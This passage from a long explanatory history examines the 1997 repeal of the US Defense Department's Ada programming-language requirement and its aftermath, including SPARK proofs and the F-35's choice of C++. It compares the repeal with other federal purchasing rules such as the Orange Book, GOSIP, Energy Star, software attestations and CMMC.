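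The software in this case would have met a requirement to use Ada, and it gave a warning of the error, but the rocket was still lost. One accident is little evidence of how often Ada programs fail, but it shows why requiring a language cannot replace requiring tests of the finished system under realistic conditions.

### Skill, process and missing records

The National Research Council searched for better data and found that supporters of Ada had collected most of what existed. Comparable records for the department's C and C++ projects were missing, and organizations may have reported mainly their successes. The council found little data that contradicted the case for Ada, but it acknowledged that nobody had made an organized effort to promote other languages for weapons. The lack of contrary evidence is therefore only weak support for Ada.

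An official at the Air Force's Electronic Systems Center told the council that Ada projects succeeded much more often than others, and supported this with case studies. Careful management may again explain part of the difference.

Adopting Ada could also improve a team's methods. In 1986 the computer scientist Fred Brooks predicted that Ada's greatest contribution would come from the training in modern design that programmers received when switching to it. NASA's experience fits his prediction, since Fortran teams gained from methods that had arrived with Ada. A buyer might therefore get much of the benefit by requiring the training and methods and letting suppliers choose the language.

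Even so, Ada probably did reduce defects compared with C. Verdix's programmers worked in both languages and left far fewer bugs in their Ada code. Reifer's figures also show fewer defects in Ada, and Ada's checks could plausibly explain the difference. The size of the effect is much less certain. A sixfold reduction is probably too much to expect elsewhere, given Boeing's experience and the small difference at NASA. The evidence against C++ is weaker because it comes mainly from Reifer's data and from companies new to the language.

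Ada software cost less in some comparisons and more in others, depending on the type of software and how costs were counted. None of these comparisons followed similar weapon systems through the decades of maintenance in which the department expected Ada to pay for itself.

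## 1996 onwards: the review, the repeal and what became of Ada

In 1996 Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary of defense who oversaw the Ada requirement, asked the National Research Council to review it, and the department paid for the study. The council appointed a committee of twelve, led by Barry Boehm, a software economist at the University of Southern California. The committee presented its findings to Pentagon officials on 31 October 1996.

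Two committee members, Walker Royce of Rational and Tucker Taft of Intermetrics, worked for companies that sold Ada products, as the National Research Council disclosed in an endnote. Part of the money the committee recommended would have gone to companies like theirs. However, the findings did not please the Ada industry. Ralph Crafts of the compiler maker OC Systems called the report a "publicity disaster for the Ada community", according to Route Fifty, which also noted that the committee had no military members.

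### What the review recommended

The committee wanted to keep the Ada requirement for warfighting software and drop it for everything else. Software counted as warfighting if few commercial products or experts could do the job and it had to be faster or more reliable than commercial software. The test applied to each subsystem separately. In the Navy's Aegis combat system, for example, the weapon controls would need Ada, but the databases and screen displays could use commercial products. Simulators, training systems and diagnostic tools did not count as warfighting software, even when they supported a weapon.

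Boehm told Nextgov, in *Report suggests DOD limit Ada use*, that the committee had avoided the usual term "command and control" because that term covered many logistics and support systems. He said the best way to build those systems was to combine commercial products, and that Ada offered no advantage in doing so.

Even warfighting software would need Ada only if it met several further conditions, which the committee wrote into a model order, the National Academies' *DOD Draft Software Management Policy Directive*:

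- The government would direct the software's maintenance.
- The subsystem had more than 10,000 lines or was critical to the mission.
- No commercial product or higher-level tool could do the job better.
- No analysis of life-cycle cost justified another language.
- The code was new or re-engineered.

At least 95 percent of such a subsystem had to be in Ada, which left room for small amounts of connecting code. The committee admitted that it chose these thresholds by judgment. It thought a limit of 3,000 lines was too low and 30,000 too high.

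The committee also wanted to replace waivers, which many projects had never requested, with a review of each project's whole software plan. A board with at least five software experts would examine the design, schedule, budget and choice of language together. A project could not enter its first two major milestone reviews until the board had approved its plan. For most projects, the power to approve another language would move from the services' top purchasing officials to managers in charge of a family of systems.

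This would have brought the language decision to people who understood the project. But the committee's boards would need at least five software experts for every project. The committee had also found that the department was short of such experts, and it did not explain where they would all come from.

### Fifteen million dollars a year, or no requirement

The department had budgeted $10 million for Ada in fiscal year 1994 and planned to spend almost nothing by 1998. The officials responsible assumed the language was mature and that commercial companies would support it. The National Research Council's committee disagreed, and told the department to spend about $15 million a year or drop the requirement entirely. It divided the money as follows:

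| Purpose | Million dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Tools and technology for warfighting software | 8.0 |
| College courses in Ada and software engineering | 1.5 |
| Connections between Ada and commercial products | 1.0 |
| Experts to maintain the language | 0.6 |
| Compiler validation tests | 0.4 |
| Training materials and help in moving to the 1995 version of Ada | 1.0 |
| Information service | 1.0 |
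| Data on cost, defects and language use | 1.0 |
| Finding gaps in technology that hindered compliance | 0.5 |

The committee also wanted the department to use its purchasing power to get makers of computers and commercial software to support Ada. A company that sold a computer for warfighting systems would have to supply a good Ada compiler on the same day, at a reasonable price. A company that sold a database would have to supply an Ada interface and keep it up to date. In the mid-1980s most computer makers had arranged for Ada compilers, but by 1996 weapons contractors usually had to find or pay for them, which was one of the main reasons they avoided Ada.

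To justify the money, the National Research Council estimated what it would save on code that already existed. It started with 50 million lines of Ada in weapon systems, and assumed that programmers would change 8 percent of them each year at $40 a line:

50 million × 0.08 × $40 = $160 million a year

It then assumed that the investment would give programmers better tools and more experience with Ada, and that each improvement would cut costs by 8 percent:

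$160 million × 0.92 × 0.92 = about $135 million a year

The saving of about $25 million exceeded the $15 million cost. The committee called all its assumptions conservative, which was fair for the first part of the calculation. In Boehm's own database, programmers changed an average of 11 percent of embedded control software each year, and general estimates put the cost of changing weapon software at $75 a line or more.

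| Assumption | Yearly maintenance | Yearly saving | Saving minus $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's figures | $160 million | $24.6 million | +$9.6 million |
| 11 percent changed, at $75 a line | $412.5 million | $63.4 million | +$48.4 million |
| 30 million lines instead of 50 million | $96 million | $14.7 million | −$0.3 million |
| Only tools improve, or only experience | $160 million | $12.8 million | −$2.2 million |
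| Each improvement saves 4 percent, not 8 | $160 million | $12.5 million | −$2.5 million |

With the committee's cautious maintenance figures, the investment pays off only if both tools and experience improve. With the more typical figures, a total saving of less than 4 percent would be enough. The result therefore depends mainly on whether $15 million a year would improve tools and experience at all.

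The committee could reasonably expect better tools, since most of the money would go to them. Its assumption that teams would become more experienced is weaker. The average Ada team's rating in the cost model corresponded to about three years' experience, and the next rating up corresponded to six. The committee expected experience to rise with the investment and fall without it. But it set aside only $2.5 million a year for courses and training, and a team's experience depends heavily on how long its members stay. The committee also expected the better tools to take five years to arrive. If the savings grew evenly over those five years, they would total about $74 million, against $75 million spent.

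The sum is a reason to spend money on Ada but not to require it, because the department would have to maintain the old code whatever language it chose for new weapons. The committee based its case for the requirement on Ada's technical advantage in reliable, fast-reacting software, and on the department's large pool of engineers and contractors who knew both Ada and weapons. It thought an adversary would find that pool expensive to match. But the pool existed largely because the department had been buying Ada for years, so another buyer couldn't use the same argument to justify introducing a requirement.

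### Should contractors choose the language?

The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the large contractors, wanted no requirement at all. In a July 1996 position statement, it argued that a company building a weapon could evaluate programming languages the same way it evaluated commercial hardware and software. The committee agreed that many contractors and defense offices would choose well.

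The committee objected that the department usually bought one system at a time and compared bids largely on the cost of that system. Reliability and ease of change are hard to quantify, so a company could win with a cheap but fragile design. Program managers' staff often lacked the knowledge to reject such a bid. The committee therefore expected free choice to produce a mixture of strong and weak systems in a growing number of languages.

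This is a good argument for some minimum standard when a buyer cannot judge quality, but a weaker one for requiring a particular language, because an inexpert buyer can't tell a well-designed Ada program from a poor one either. The committee's plan for expert review boards was a better answer to the problem it described, provided the department could staff them, because the boards could also reject fragile designs written in Ada. Without enough experts, a language rule was at least easy to check.

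### Why Paige went further

On 27 February 1997 Paige told colleagues that he would accept all of the committee's recommendations except one. He wanted to stop requiring Ada for any system, including weapons, and make it the preferred language instead. In a second message twelve minutes later he wrote that he would support the $15 million. Harbaugh (1997) made the messages public in *(unverified) Ada mandate cancelled (Greg A would be proud)* but could not vouch for them. A department spokeswoman then confirmed Paige's position to the trade journalist John Keller.

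Paige's stated reason for ending the requirement was that it caused resentment. He thought it was the only contentious part of the department's software policy, and that a mandatory software plan would get the same results without it. Jerry Rudisin of Rational, which sold Ada tools, told Keller that the change might even help the language by reducing engineers' hostility to it. Robert Dewar, whose company sold support for the free GNAT compiler, worried that keeping the rule for weapons alone would lead everyone else to think Ada was unsuitable for them.

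The requirement also conflicted with a broader change in defense purchasing. For decades the department had used thousands of military specifications to tell suppliers in detail how to make things. On 29 June 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry issued a memorandum, *Specifications and Standards: A New Way of Doing Business*, which told the services to describe the performance they needed and to use commercial standards where they could. Program managers now generally needed a waiver to impose a military specification, but the department still required them to use Ada unless they obtained a waiver.

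Perry's policy did not repeal the Ada requirement, and Ada was an international standard as well as a military one. But Keller reported that many companies took the policy as permission to abandon Ada. The committee acknowledged that the reform could be an argument for having no language requirement.

Money may have mattered too, although Paige did not give it as a reason. The committee had said that a requirement without funding made no sense, and the department already planned to end the funding. Dropping the requirement was cheaper than continuing the funding.

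Paige could do this without asking Congress because the 1991 law had probably expired. Marilyn Corbin, the Air Force lawyer who had called the 1993 version permanent, reversed herself within three weeks in an August 1996 memorandum, reproduced in Garlington (1996), *Revised AFMC intepretation of Ada law*. A provision in a yearly spending act normally lasts only for that year unless its wording shows otherwise. Corbin now found that the last version of the Ada provision had no starting date or other wording to show that it applied beyond the year. Congress had also repeated the provision in three successive acts, which suggested that it did not consider any version permanent.

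On this reading, the legal requirement ended with the fiscal year on 30 September 1993, and the Ada requirement was only department policy for its last three and a half years. Corbin's opinion was not a court ruling, but Congress seems not to have renewed the provision after 1993.

### What the April memorandum changed

In *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, issued on 29 April 1997, Paige ordered his staff to remove the requirement from the 1987 directive and replace it with "an engineering approach to selection of the language". Projects no longer needed waivers, but they had to consider life-cycle cost, risk and the ability to work with other systems, and to record their reasons. *Ada Waivers No Longer Required by US DoD* (Kempe, 1997) listed the other factors, including safety, security, long-term maintenance, schedule and staffing. The change took effect at once, and by June the Air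 Force had issued its own order to carry it out.

The memorandum was weaker than the committee's plan, and also weaker than Paige's messages of two months earlier.

| | Committee's review | Paige in February 1997 | Memorandum of April 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada in warfighting software | Required | Preferred | One of the languages to consider |
| Review of the software plan | Compulsory before milestones | Accepted | Officials "may" review the language choice at milestones |
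| Yearly spending on Ada | $15 million | Supported | Not mentioned |

Some Ada users doubted that a preference would achieve anything. David Emery, an Ada specialist and part-time soldier, wrote that several investigations had identified a lieutenant colonel who knowingly broke the Ada rules, and that nobody had punished him. He expected offices that had ignored a requirement to ignore a preference too. Crafts said that removing a rule nobody enforced would change little, though he feared a return to the many languages of the 1970s.

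Dave Wood, a product manager at the Ada supplier Aonix, suggested giving companies that offered Ada a 20 percent advantage when the department compared software bids. For example, the department could treat a $12 million Ada bid as $9.6 million, so that it would beat a $10 million bid in C. Wood reasoned that if the department believed Ada saved money later, it should be willing to pay more at the start. His company would have profited, but the proposal would also have given bidders and program managers a reason to choose Ada before the contract was signed, which the Ada requirement had not done.

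Larry Kilgallen, another Ada user, preferred to make suppliers responsible for life-cycle costs and for damage caused by errors. Garlington replied that nobody had worked out how. The department certified software as correct before accepting it, which made it hard to blame the supplier afterwards. It also could not charge a company for maintenance that somebody else carried out. He predicted that purchase prices would fall under the new policy, that the department would do less maintenance, and that the result would look good because nobody could easily measure the cost of maintenance left undone.

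The $15 million program apparently never started. Paige had already announced he would retire, so the plan was about to lose its main supporter. The Ada Joint Program Office had been due to shut in June 1997 but stayed open another year. Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998) reported its closure. The office had supported Ada training for more than 7,000 military personnel, and this training would end. Congress questioned the decision and cited the committee's advice to keep funding Ada.

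### The F-35 chooses C++

The biggest test of the new policy was the Joint Strike Fighter, later called the F-35. In November 1996, Nextgov's *It's Ada vs. the commercial world* had described Ada's position in weapons and aircraft electronics as unchallenged. Lockheed Martin had used Ada for most of the F-22 fighter's software, and an engineer whom Praca quoted in an online forum recalled that Ada had worked very well on the company's C-130J transport plane.

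The F-35 seemed likely to follow. In April 2000 Ada users discussed a press release about Lockheed's choice of Ada tools for the aircraft in the thread *Lockheed Martin Chooses Green Hills Ada for Joint Strike Fighter* (Dennison, 2000). Lockheed won the main contract in October 2001. Within weeks, Card (2001), in *JSF Avionics Software will be C++*, reported that Ada would remain only in older components and in parts from subcontractors, such as the engine controls. Another forum member, Ian (2001), said that Lockheed planned to reuse much of its work on the X-35 prototype and expected to need 4 to 6 million lines of code. These reports were informal, but the aircraft's software did turn out to be mostly C and C++.

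Lockheed's engineers later explained the choice in a talk with Bjarne Stroustrup, the creator of C++. They said that they wanted a language that suited their object-oriented design, that the engineers they hoped to recruit had little interest in Ada, and that Ada's tools were in decline. The first reason is not very convincing, because the 1995 version of Ada supported object-oriented programming. The other two match the problems that the National Research Council had described in 1996.

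Lockheed used only part of C++. With Stroustrup's help, it wrote a coding standard of more than 200 rules, which the Software Engineering Institute cites in its guidance on secure programming. The rules ban recursion, in which a function calls itself, and requests for more memory once a program is running normally. They also ban exceptions, one of the features Hoare had called dangerous in Ada. Analysis tools check the code for many violations. Lockheed replaced some of Ada's built-in checks with its own rules and tools, and argued that this made C++ reliable enough.

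No published comparison shows whether Lockheed was right. The F-35's software has repeatedly been late, but the F-22's mostly Ada software also had serious problems during testing. The two aircraft differ too much in size and complexity for their delays to be much evidence about the languages.

### How much the repeal mattered

Ada's commercial decline began well before 1997. Employers rarely asked for it, few leading universities taught it, and its suppliers were merging. The planned end of government funding and the first plan to close the Ada office also came before the repeal. In March 1997, before Paige signed the memorandum, Dewar wrote that most computer makers were supporting the 1995 version of Ada less than they had supported the original. He thought they no longer believed the department was serious about Ada. The National Research Council had already found that uncertainty over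 the policy was making it harder to raise money for Ada products.

Technical merit did not guarantee commercial use either. Xerox compared Ada with C++ and two other languages for the software inside its machines and judged Ada the best in features and cost, but it continued to write most of that software in C and C++.

The repeal's clearest effect was to let a new weapon use C++ without a waiver. This probably made it easier to choose C++ for the F-35, but it does not explain the choice. Lockheed was apparently still planning to use Ada three years after the repeal, and part of the F-22 had received a waiver for C++ under the old rule. Engineers interested in Ada would have been scarce either way. Keeping the requirement and spending the $15 million might have slowed the decline of Ada's tools, but keeping the requirement alone would probably have led to more waivers and more evasion.

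In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Ada business rebounds in post-mandate software world*, Ben Brosgol, a longtime Ada specialist, said that suppliers had learned from the 1980s and had reliable compilers ready when the 1995 version of the language came into wide use. Prices had fallen and free tools were available. He conceded that Ada was "no longer at the hottest edges of development".

### SPARK and machine-checked proof

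The most important technical development since the repeal has been in SPARK, the restricted form of Ada. Its tools can prove, before a program runs, that it is free of certain errors that ordinary Ada would catch only at run time.

The programmer states what must be true before and after each part of the program runs. The following procedure raises an aircraft's altitude. It uses the earlier example's `Feet` type, which allows values from 0 to 60,000.

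```ada
procedure Climb_By (Altitude : in out Feet; Amount : in Feet)
  with Pre  => Altitude <= 60_000 - Amount,
       Post => Altitude = Altitude'Old + Amount
is
begin
   Altitude := Altitude + Amount;
end Climb_By;
```

The line marked `Pre` is a condition that must hold before the procedure starts, and `Post` is one that must hold when it finishes. SPARK's tools turn each possible failure into a logical statement and pass it to automatic theorem provers. Here they must show that the sum can never exceed 60,000. The proof succeeds only with the `Pre` line, because without it an altitude of 59,000 and a climb of 1,640 would break the limit. The tools then check that the condition holds everywhere the program uses `Climb_By`.

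Once the tools have proved that a check can never fail, the programmer can safely switch it off so that it doesn't slow the finished program. This takes extra work during development, because programmers have to write the conditions and sometimes help the provers.

A SPARK proof depends on the assumptions engineers give it. SPARK's tools would have flagged the unprotected number conversion in Ariane 5's software. The engineers could have cleared the warning by stating a maximum horizontal speed that held for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. Even so, the limit would have been written in the program, where engineers reusing the code would have been more likely to notice it.

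In 2003 the National Security Agency paid the British company Praxis to test whether such methods were affordable. Praxis built part of a secure entry system called Tokeneer, using about 10,000 lines of SPARK. A small team did the work in about 260 person-days. Independent testers found no defects, though researchers later found a few in the published code. The experiment showed that a small expert team could produce very reliable software at a reasonable cost, but it didn't test whether ordinary contractors could do the same on a large weapons project.

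### Ada and the old defense code today

Ada survives mainly where failures have serious consequences and outside authorities demand evidence of safety. For the driverless Line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998, engineers proved the safety-critical software correct in a mathematical notation and then translated it into Ada. British air traffic controllers use a system written in SPARK, a subset of Ada, to predict conflicts between aircraft. The Rosetta comet probe also ran Ada software, and students at Vermont Technical College used SPARK to program a small satellite that launched in 2013 and worked in orbit for two years.

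Aircraft and railway regulators generally ask the supplier for evidence that the software is safe, rather than requiring a particular language. Producing that evidence is expensive, so a language that prevents errors early can save the supplier money before delivery. Defense contractors under the Ada requirement, by contrast, often did not benefit from savings in maintenance.

The chip designer NVIDIA adopted SPARK without any government requirement. In 2018 it rewrote two small security programs from C into SPARK as a trial, then began using SPARK for some of the software that starts and protects its chips. NVIDIA chose SPARK because testing cannot show that software has no security flaws. According to AdaCore, which sells the tools, NVIDIA had more than 50 developers trained in SPARK by 2022 and found the new code about as fast as C. AdaCore has an interest in promoting this account, but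 NVIDIA's decision is good evidence that a commercial company will accept extra development work when a flaw could damage its main product. The rewritten programs are a small part of the company's software.

Ada is still being developed. The 2012 revision of its international standard added conditions like `Pre` and `Post`, and the latest revision appeared in 2023. But Ada has a strong competitor in Rust, a newer language whose compiler rejects many memory errors and which has attracted far more commercial interest.

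Much less is known about the department's old Ada code. No public survey has repeated the 1994 count, so nobody outside the department can say how many of the 50 million lines are still in use. Some still run on aircraft such as the F-22 and the C-130J. The National Research Council feared that, without support, the code would become as hard to maintain as code in JOVIAL and CMS-2, the services' own older languages. A few companies still sell Ada compilers for military computers, and the free GNAT compiler continues to gain support for new processors, an advantage that JOVIAL and CMS-2 lacked.

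In 2024 the department's research agency, DARPA, announced a program called TRACTOR to translate old C code into Rust automatically. C is one of the languages that Ada was meant to keep out of weapons.

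## 1987 to 2026: other requirements written into government computer purchases

The Ada requirement may have failed for reasons specific to programming languages, or because the government is generally bad at changing computer products through its purchases. Other American cases help distinguish between these explanations. They concern secure operating systems, network protocols, energy-saving computers, software development practices and the security of contractors' networks. Only some were about safety, but in each the government asked suppliers for something most other customers were not demanding.

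### Secure operating systems: "C2 by '92"

In August 1983, two months after the Defense Department first ordered the use of Ada, its computer security center published criteria for judging whether an operating system could protect secrets, which became known as the Orange Book. Lipner (2015) recounted in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the people who wrote the criteria expected suppliers to start with a modest rating and work up to higher ones. Lipner had reviewed the criteria before publication and later created Microsoft's program for secure software development.

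To earn C2, the modest rating, an operating system had to make each user log in, let users decide who could open their files, record what users did, and prevent anyone from recovering data left in reused memory or disk space. Ratings of B1 and above also required mandatory controls, under which the system labels each file with its level of secrecy and stops people without clearance from reading it, even if the file's owner wants to share it.

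In July 1987 a federal committee on information security gave agencies five years to put at least the C2 level of protection on every shared system that held classified or sensitive information, unless all the users were entitled to see everything on it. Baker's *Assessing Controlled Access Protection*, a guide for Defense Department analysts, reproduced the policy, whose slogan was "C2 by '92".

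The security center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), evaluated the products. Its teams read the supplier's confidential design documents, tested the product and checked its manuals, and then a review board considered the rating. Suppliers found the outcome hard to predict. An early draft of the Orange Book named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a likely C2 product, but in 1984 RACF received only a C1 rating. It apparently lacked the protection for reused storage, which IBM's engineers thought would slow the machine too much. A competing product that included this protection received a C2 rating.

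Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 products, although the Orange Book required very little at that level. Suppliers hired people to write documents that their own programmers had no use for. One participant in an online forum in 1988 described security-relevant matters as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

Evaluations were slow. By 1990 the center was completing about five a year. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) said that evaluation could begin only after the supplier had built the product, which delayed secure systems on their way to market. Another chapter of the report, *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, added that ratings often arrived after newer technology had replaced the product. The center completed only six evaluations at all levels in 1992, the deadline year, and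 reached a peak of 17 in 1994. Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996, but according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999), it completed its C2 evaluation only in December 1999, less than three months before Windows 2000 replaced it.

Suppliers without a rating lost few sales. The council's committee looked at 30 federal requests for proposals from 1989. Only 13 specified the government's security standards, and five had no security requirements. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no conforming machines were available. Agencies that were supposed to buy rated products tended to buy whatever met their needs and worked with their existing equipment.

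The rule still had an effect, because most large suppliers submitted their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation instead of making a special government edition. Private customers therefore received the same features. Lipner thought it an open question whether suppliers would have added these features without the rule. They had some commercial reason to, because companies with many people sharing one mainframe were already buying add-on software to control access.

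Systems with the higher ratings never had a comparable market. Digital Equipment cancelled the evaluation of its high-security system in 1990 because too few customers wanted the system, and IBM gave away a B2 version of its Xenix operating system instead of continuing to sell it. Mandatory controls also made computers harder to use. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried them in a military message system, the result was almost unusable. Lipner concluded that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how suppliers built their products.

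### The Common Criteria

Other countries had meanwhile created their own evaluation schemes, so a supplier selling abroad had to have its product evaluated twice. At the end of the 1990s an international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book. From July 2002, American policy required agencies to buy evaluated security products for national security systems, which hold classified information or support intelligence work. Suppliers now chose and paid a commercial laboratory to test their products, and a government program managed by NSA reviewed the results.

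A certificate meant only that the product did what its supplier claimed. The supplier wrote the claims, and if the laboratory found a flaw in one feature, the supplier could withdraw that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it.

GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) still found benefits. Program officials said nearly every evaluation uncovered flaws and led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven suppliers GAO visited said the process had improved how they developed software. The number of products evaluated in the United States rose from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, which suggests the requirement attracted suppliers. But 10 of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products reported difficulties, and all 10 said the versions on the approved list were out of date.

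Nobody had measured whether evaluated products were more secure. The laboratories had recorded the flaws they found, but the program had not collected those records, and officials blamed confidentiality agreements with suppliers. GAO had made a similar complaint about Ada in 1989. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro said evaluation did some good but was "not cost-effective". Lipner wrote that evaluated products had fared no better under attack than others.

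In 2014 the American program stopped evaluating whole operating systems because the security benefit did not justify the cost. It switched to narrow tests of specified features, and the requirement still exists in this lighter form. NSA's *CSfC Components List*, a catalogue of commercial products approved for protecting classified data, includes a product whose evaluation finished in January 2026.

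### Network protocols: GOSIP

In the 1980s, two families of protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data, competed to connect machines from different makers. The Defense Department had funded the development of TCP/IP, which ran the early Internet. International standards bodies were still designing the other family, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The US government chose OSI for its purchases and wrote the choice into a standard called the Government OSI Profile, or GOSIP.

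The government adopted the standard in February 1989 and began enforcing it on 15 August 1990. According to *GOSIP Overview*, a technical summary from the time, the standard was "compulsory and binding" for new networking products and major upgrades. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) arranged for accredited laboratories to test products. Its *GOSIP Conformance and Interoperation Testing and Registration* (1991) advised buyers to make the tests a condition of their contracts.

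The tests checked whether a product could use OSI, but agencies did not have to turn it on. According to a history quoted in the mailing-list discussion *GOSIP & compliance*, many network administrators kept running TCP/IP and pointed out that the rule covered only what they bought. Similarly, a contractor who wrote software in Ada and then switched off the run-time checks still met the Ada requirement.

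Administrators had good reasons to prefer TCP/IP. It worked, and they could buy it immediately, while OSI products were scarce and came with a confusing choice of options. According to History of Computer Communications, an online history, an industry group set up to promote OSI chose TCP/IP for its own internal network in 1987. A researcher there conceded that this "may look bad", but the group made the choice because its computer supplier did not yet support OSI.

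The government also funded OSI's competitor, the Internet, which two federal agencies supported throughout the 1980s while the Commerce Department promoted OSI (Internet Hall of Fame, 2015). The Hall of Fame honours the Internet's builders and is not a neutral source on OSI, which it calls a hodgepodge designed by committees. But its explanation for the outcome is plausible. OSI's designers took years to agree on each standard, while Internet engineers tested working prototypes and corrected them as they went.

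A supplier that ignored OSI risked losing federal sales, at least in principle, and many companies built OSI products. *Validated Products List* (Kailey, 1995), compiled for NIST, still included the tested ones in April 1995. The government removed the requirement the following month (Federal Register, 1995). By then, a federal panel had concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs.

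GOSIP depended on private customers even more than Ada did. A weapon program written in Ada works equally well whether or not banks use the language, but a network becomes more useful as more people join it. Once universities and companies had settled on TCP/IP, an agency using only OSI would have cut itself off from them.

### Energy Star computers

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched Energy Star in 1992 as a voluntary program that let manufacturers put its logo on computers that used little power while idle. In April 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to buy such machines. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993), called the government "the largest purchaser of computer equipment in the world" and said it could therefore speed up the move to energy-efficient computers. According to *Specifying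 energy efficiency to stimulate the market*, the rule applied to all federal purchases of small computers and their monitors and printers after 18 October 1993.

Compliance cost manufacturers very little. A computer had to use no more than 30 watts when idle, which makers could achieve with sleep modes like those they had already developed to save laptop batteries. EPA's *Purchasing An Energy Star Computer* told buyers that a qualifying machine had all the performance features of an ordinary one. Buyers also saved on electricity. A computer that sat idle for 5,000 hours a year and used 30 watts instead of 80 would save 250 kilowatt-hours, worth $20 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

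By the end of 1994, more than 2,000 models had qualified and every major manufacturer had joined. Companies sold the same models to everyone, so this is the clearest case of a federal purchasing requirement that reached private customers. The order was probably not the only cause, because EPA had begun recruiting manufacturers the year before the order and the logo helped them sell to the public.

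Anyone with a power meter could measure a computer's power use, but for years EPA largely relied on manufacturers' own claims that their products met the Energy Star requirements. In 2010 GAO investigators obtained the Energy Star label for 15 fictitious products, including a gas-powered alarm clock. EPA then began requiring independent testing.

The rule worked less well when compliance became harder. In May 1997 Intel introduced the Pentium II, a processor that was much faster but used much more power. Nextgov's *Pentium IIs noncompliant with EPA regs* (1997) reported that manufacturers were struggling to keep their fastest computers under the limit. Agencies needed a waiver to buy a machine that exceeded it, but many bought such machines without requesting one, just as program managers had avoided Ada without requesting waivers.

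The government kept the requirement and later dealt with the gap between buying a feature and using it, which had also weakened GOSIP. *Product Purchasing and Computer Power Management for Federal Agencies* explains that a 2005 law required agencies to buy energy-efficient products and that a separate presidential order required them to turn on their computers' sleep features.

### Signed statements about secure development

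In 2020 the government learned that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, which several federal agencies had installed. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which called for stricter security in the software agencies bought. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, told them to obtain an attestation, a signed statement that the supplier meets a requirement, from their software suppliers.

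The government published a standard form in March 2024. A company's chief executive, or someone authorized to act for the company, had to confirm that it:

- built its software in a secure environment, with measures such as multi-factor login and monitoring;
- made a good-faith effort to secure the code it obtained from others;
- kept records of where its components came from;
- used automated tools to look for vulnerabilities.

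The form covered methods and let suppliers choose the programming language. Officials separately advised using languages that prevent memory errors, but this was never a condition of purchase.

Signing took little effort, but a company with poor practices might have had to spend heavily before it could sign honestly. A supplier that could not confirm everything could submit a plan for closing the gaps, and the agency could then ask OMB for an extension. Knowingly signing a false statement could be a crime. Agencies could ask for more evidence or accept an outside assessment, but most statements needed no independent check.

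In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered officials to prepare contract rules that would make suppliers submit evidence with their statements. A central agency would check the evidence, and officials could refer failures to the Attorney General. President Trump cancelled these provisions in June, before they took effect.

The original requirement ended on 23 January 2026, when OMB director Vought withdrew it in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and neglected insecure hardware. Each agency must now set its own policy according to its risks. It may still use the form, and it may require suppliers to list the components in their software.

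Vought was right that the process was unproven, since nobody had published figures showing that companies that signed had fewer flaws or break-ins. But he offered no evidence that the form had displaced better security work, and the government-wide process had run for less than two years. The change may not reduce paperwork. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) expected the lack of a common process to increase uncertainty for suppliers. A supplier also has less reason to change its standard product if each agency asks for something different.

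### The Defense Department's cybersecurity certification

The Defense Department was adding checks while civilian agencies were relaxing theirs. Since the end of 2017, its contractors had been required to meet 110 security requirements on any of their own computer systems that held sensitive but unclassified defense information. The department relied mostly on contractors' own reports of whether they complied. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds formal assessments, and the department began writing it into contracts on 10 November 2025.

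| Level | Information on the contractor's systems | Security requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or an accredited outside company, every three years |
| 3 | The most sensitive unclassified information | The same 110 plus 24 more | The government, every three years |

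The department planned to require only self-assessments in most contracts with the requirement during the first year. Under its schedule, outside certification was to become usual for more sensitive work on 10 November 2026, with full adoption in 2028. At every level, a senior company official must confirm each year that the company still complies. Officials can waive the requirement for a particular purchase, and contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products are exempt, as they were from Ada.

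The department estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years. The estimate excludes the cost of the security measures because the department reasoned that contractors should already have been paying for them. A company that refuses certification can't win the contract. This seriously threatens a firm that depends on defense work, but a business with many other customers may decide to stop selling to the department.

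A company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money can owe much more under the False Claims Act, up to three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who reports the fraud by bringing a lawsuit usually receives 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. This gives employees, who can see what the company really does, a reason to come forward, while nobody had a comparable reason to report violations of the Ada requirement.

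The Justice Department has used the act mainly to enforce the older security terms. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, gave itself a score of 104 in 2021 on a scale from minus 203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was minus 142. It did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. Two months later Raytheon and the company that had bought its cybersecurity business agreed to pay $8.4 million over allegations that Raytheon had used a non-compliant internal system for work on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts.

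Those cases concerned the contractors' own networks, but in July 2025 Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA, settled a case about its products. It paid $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold agencies machines with insecure software while claiming to meet security standards. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. Settlements like these usually involve no admission of liability, so they are better evidence of what a false statement can cost than of how common such statements are.

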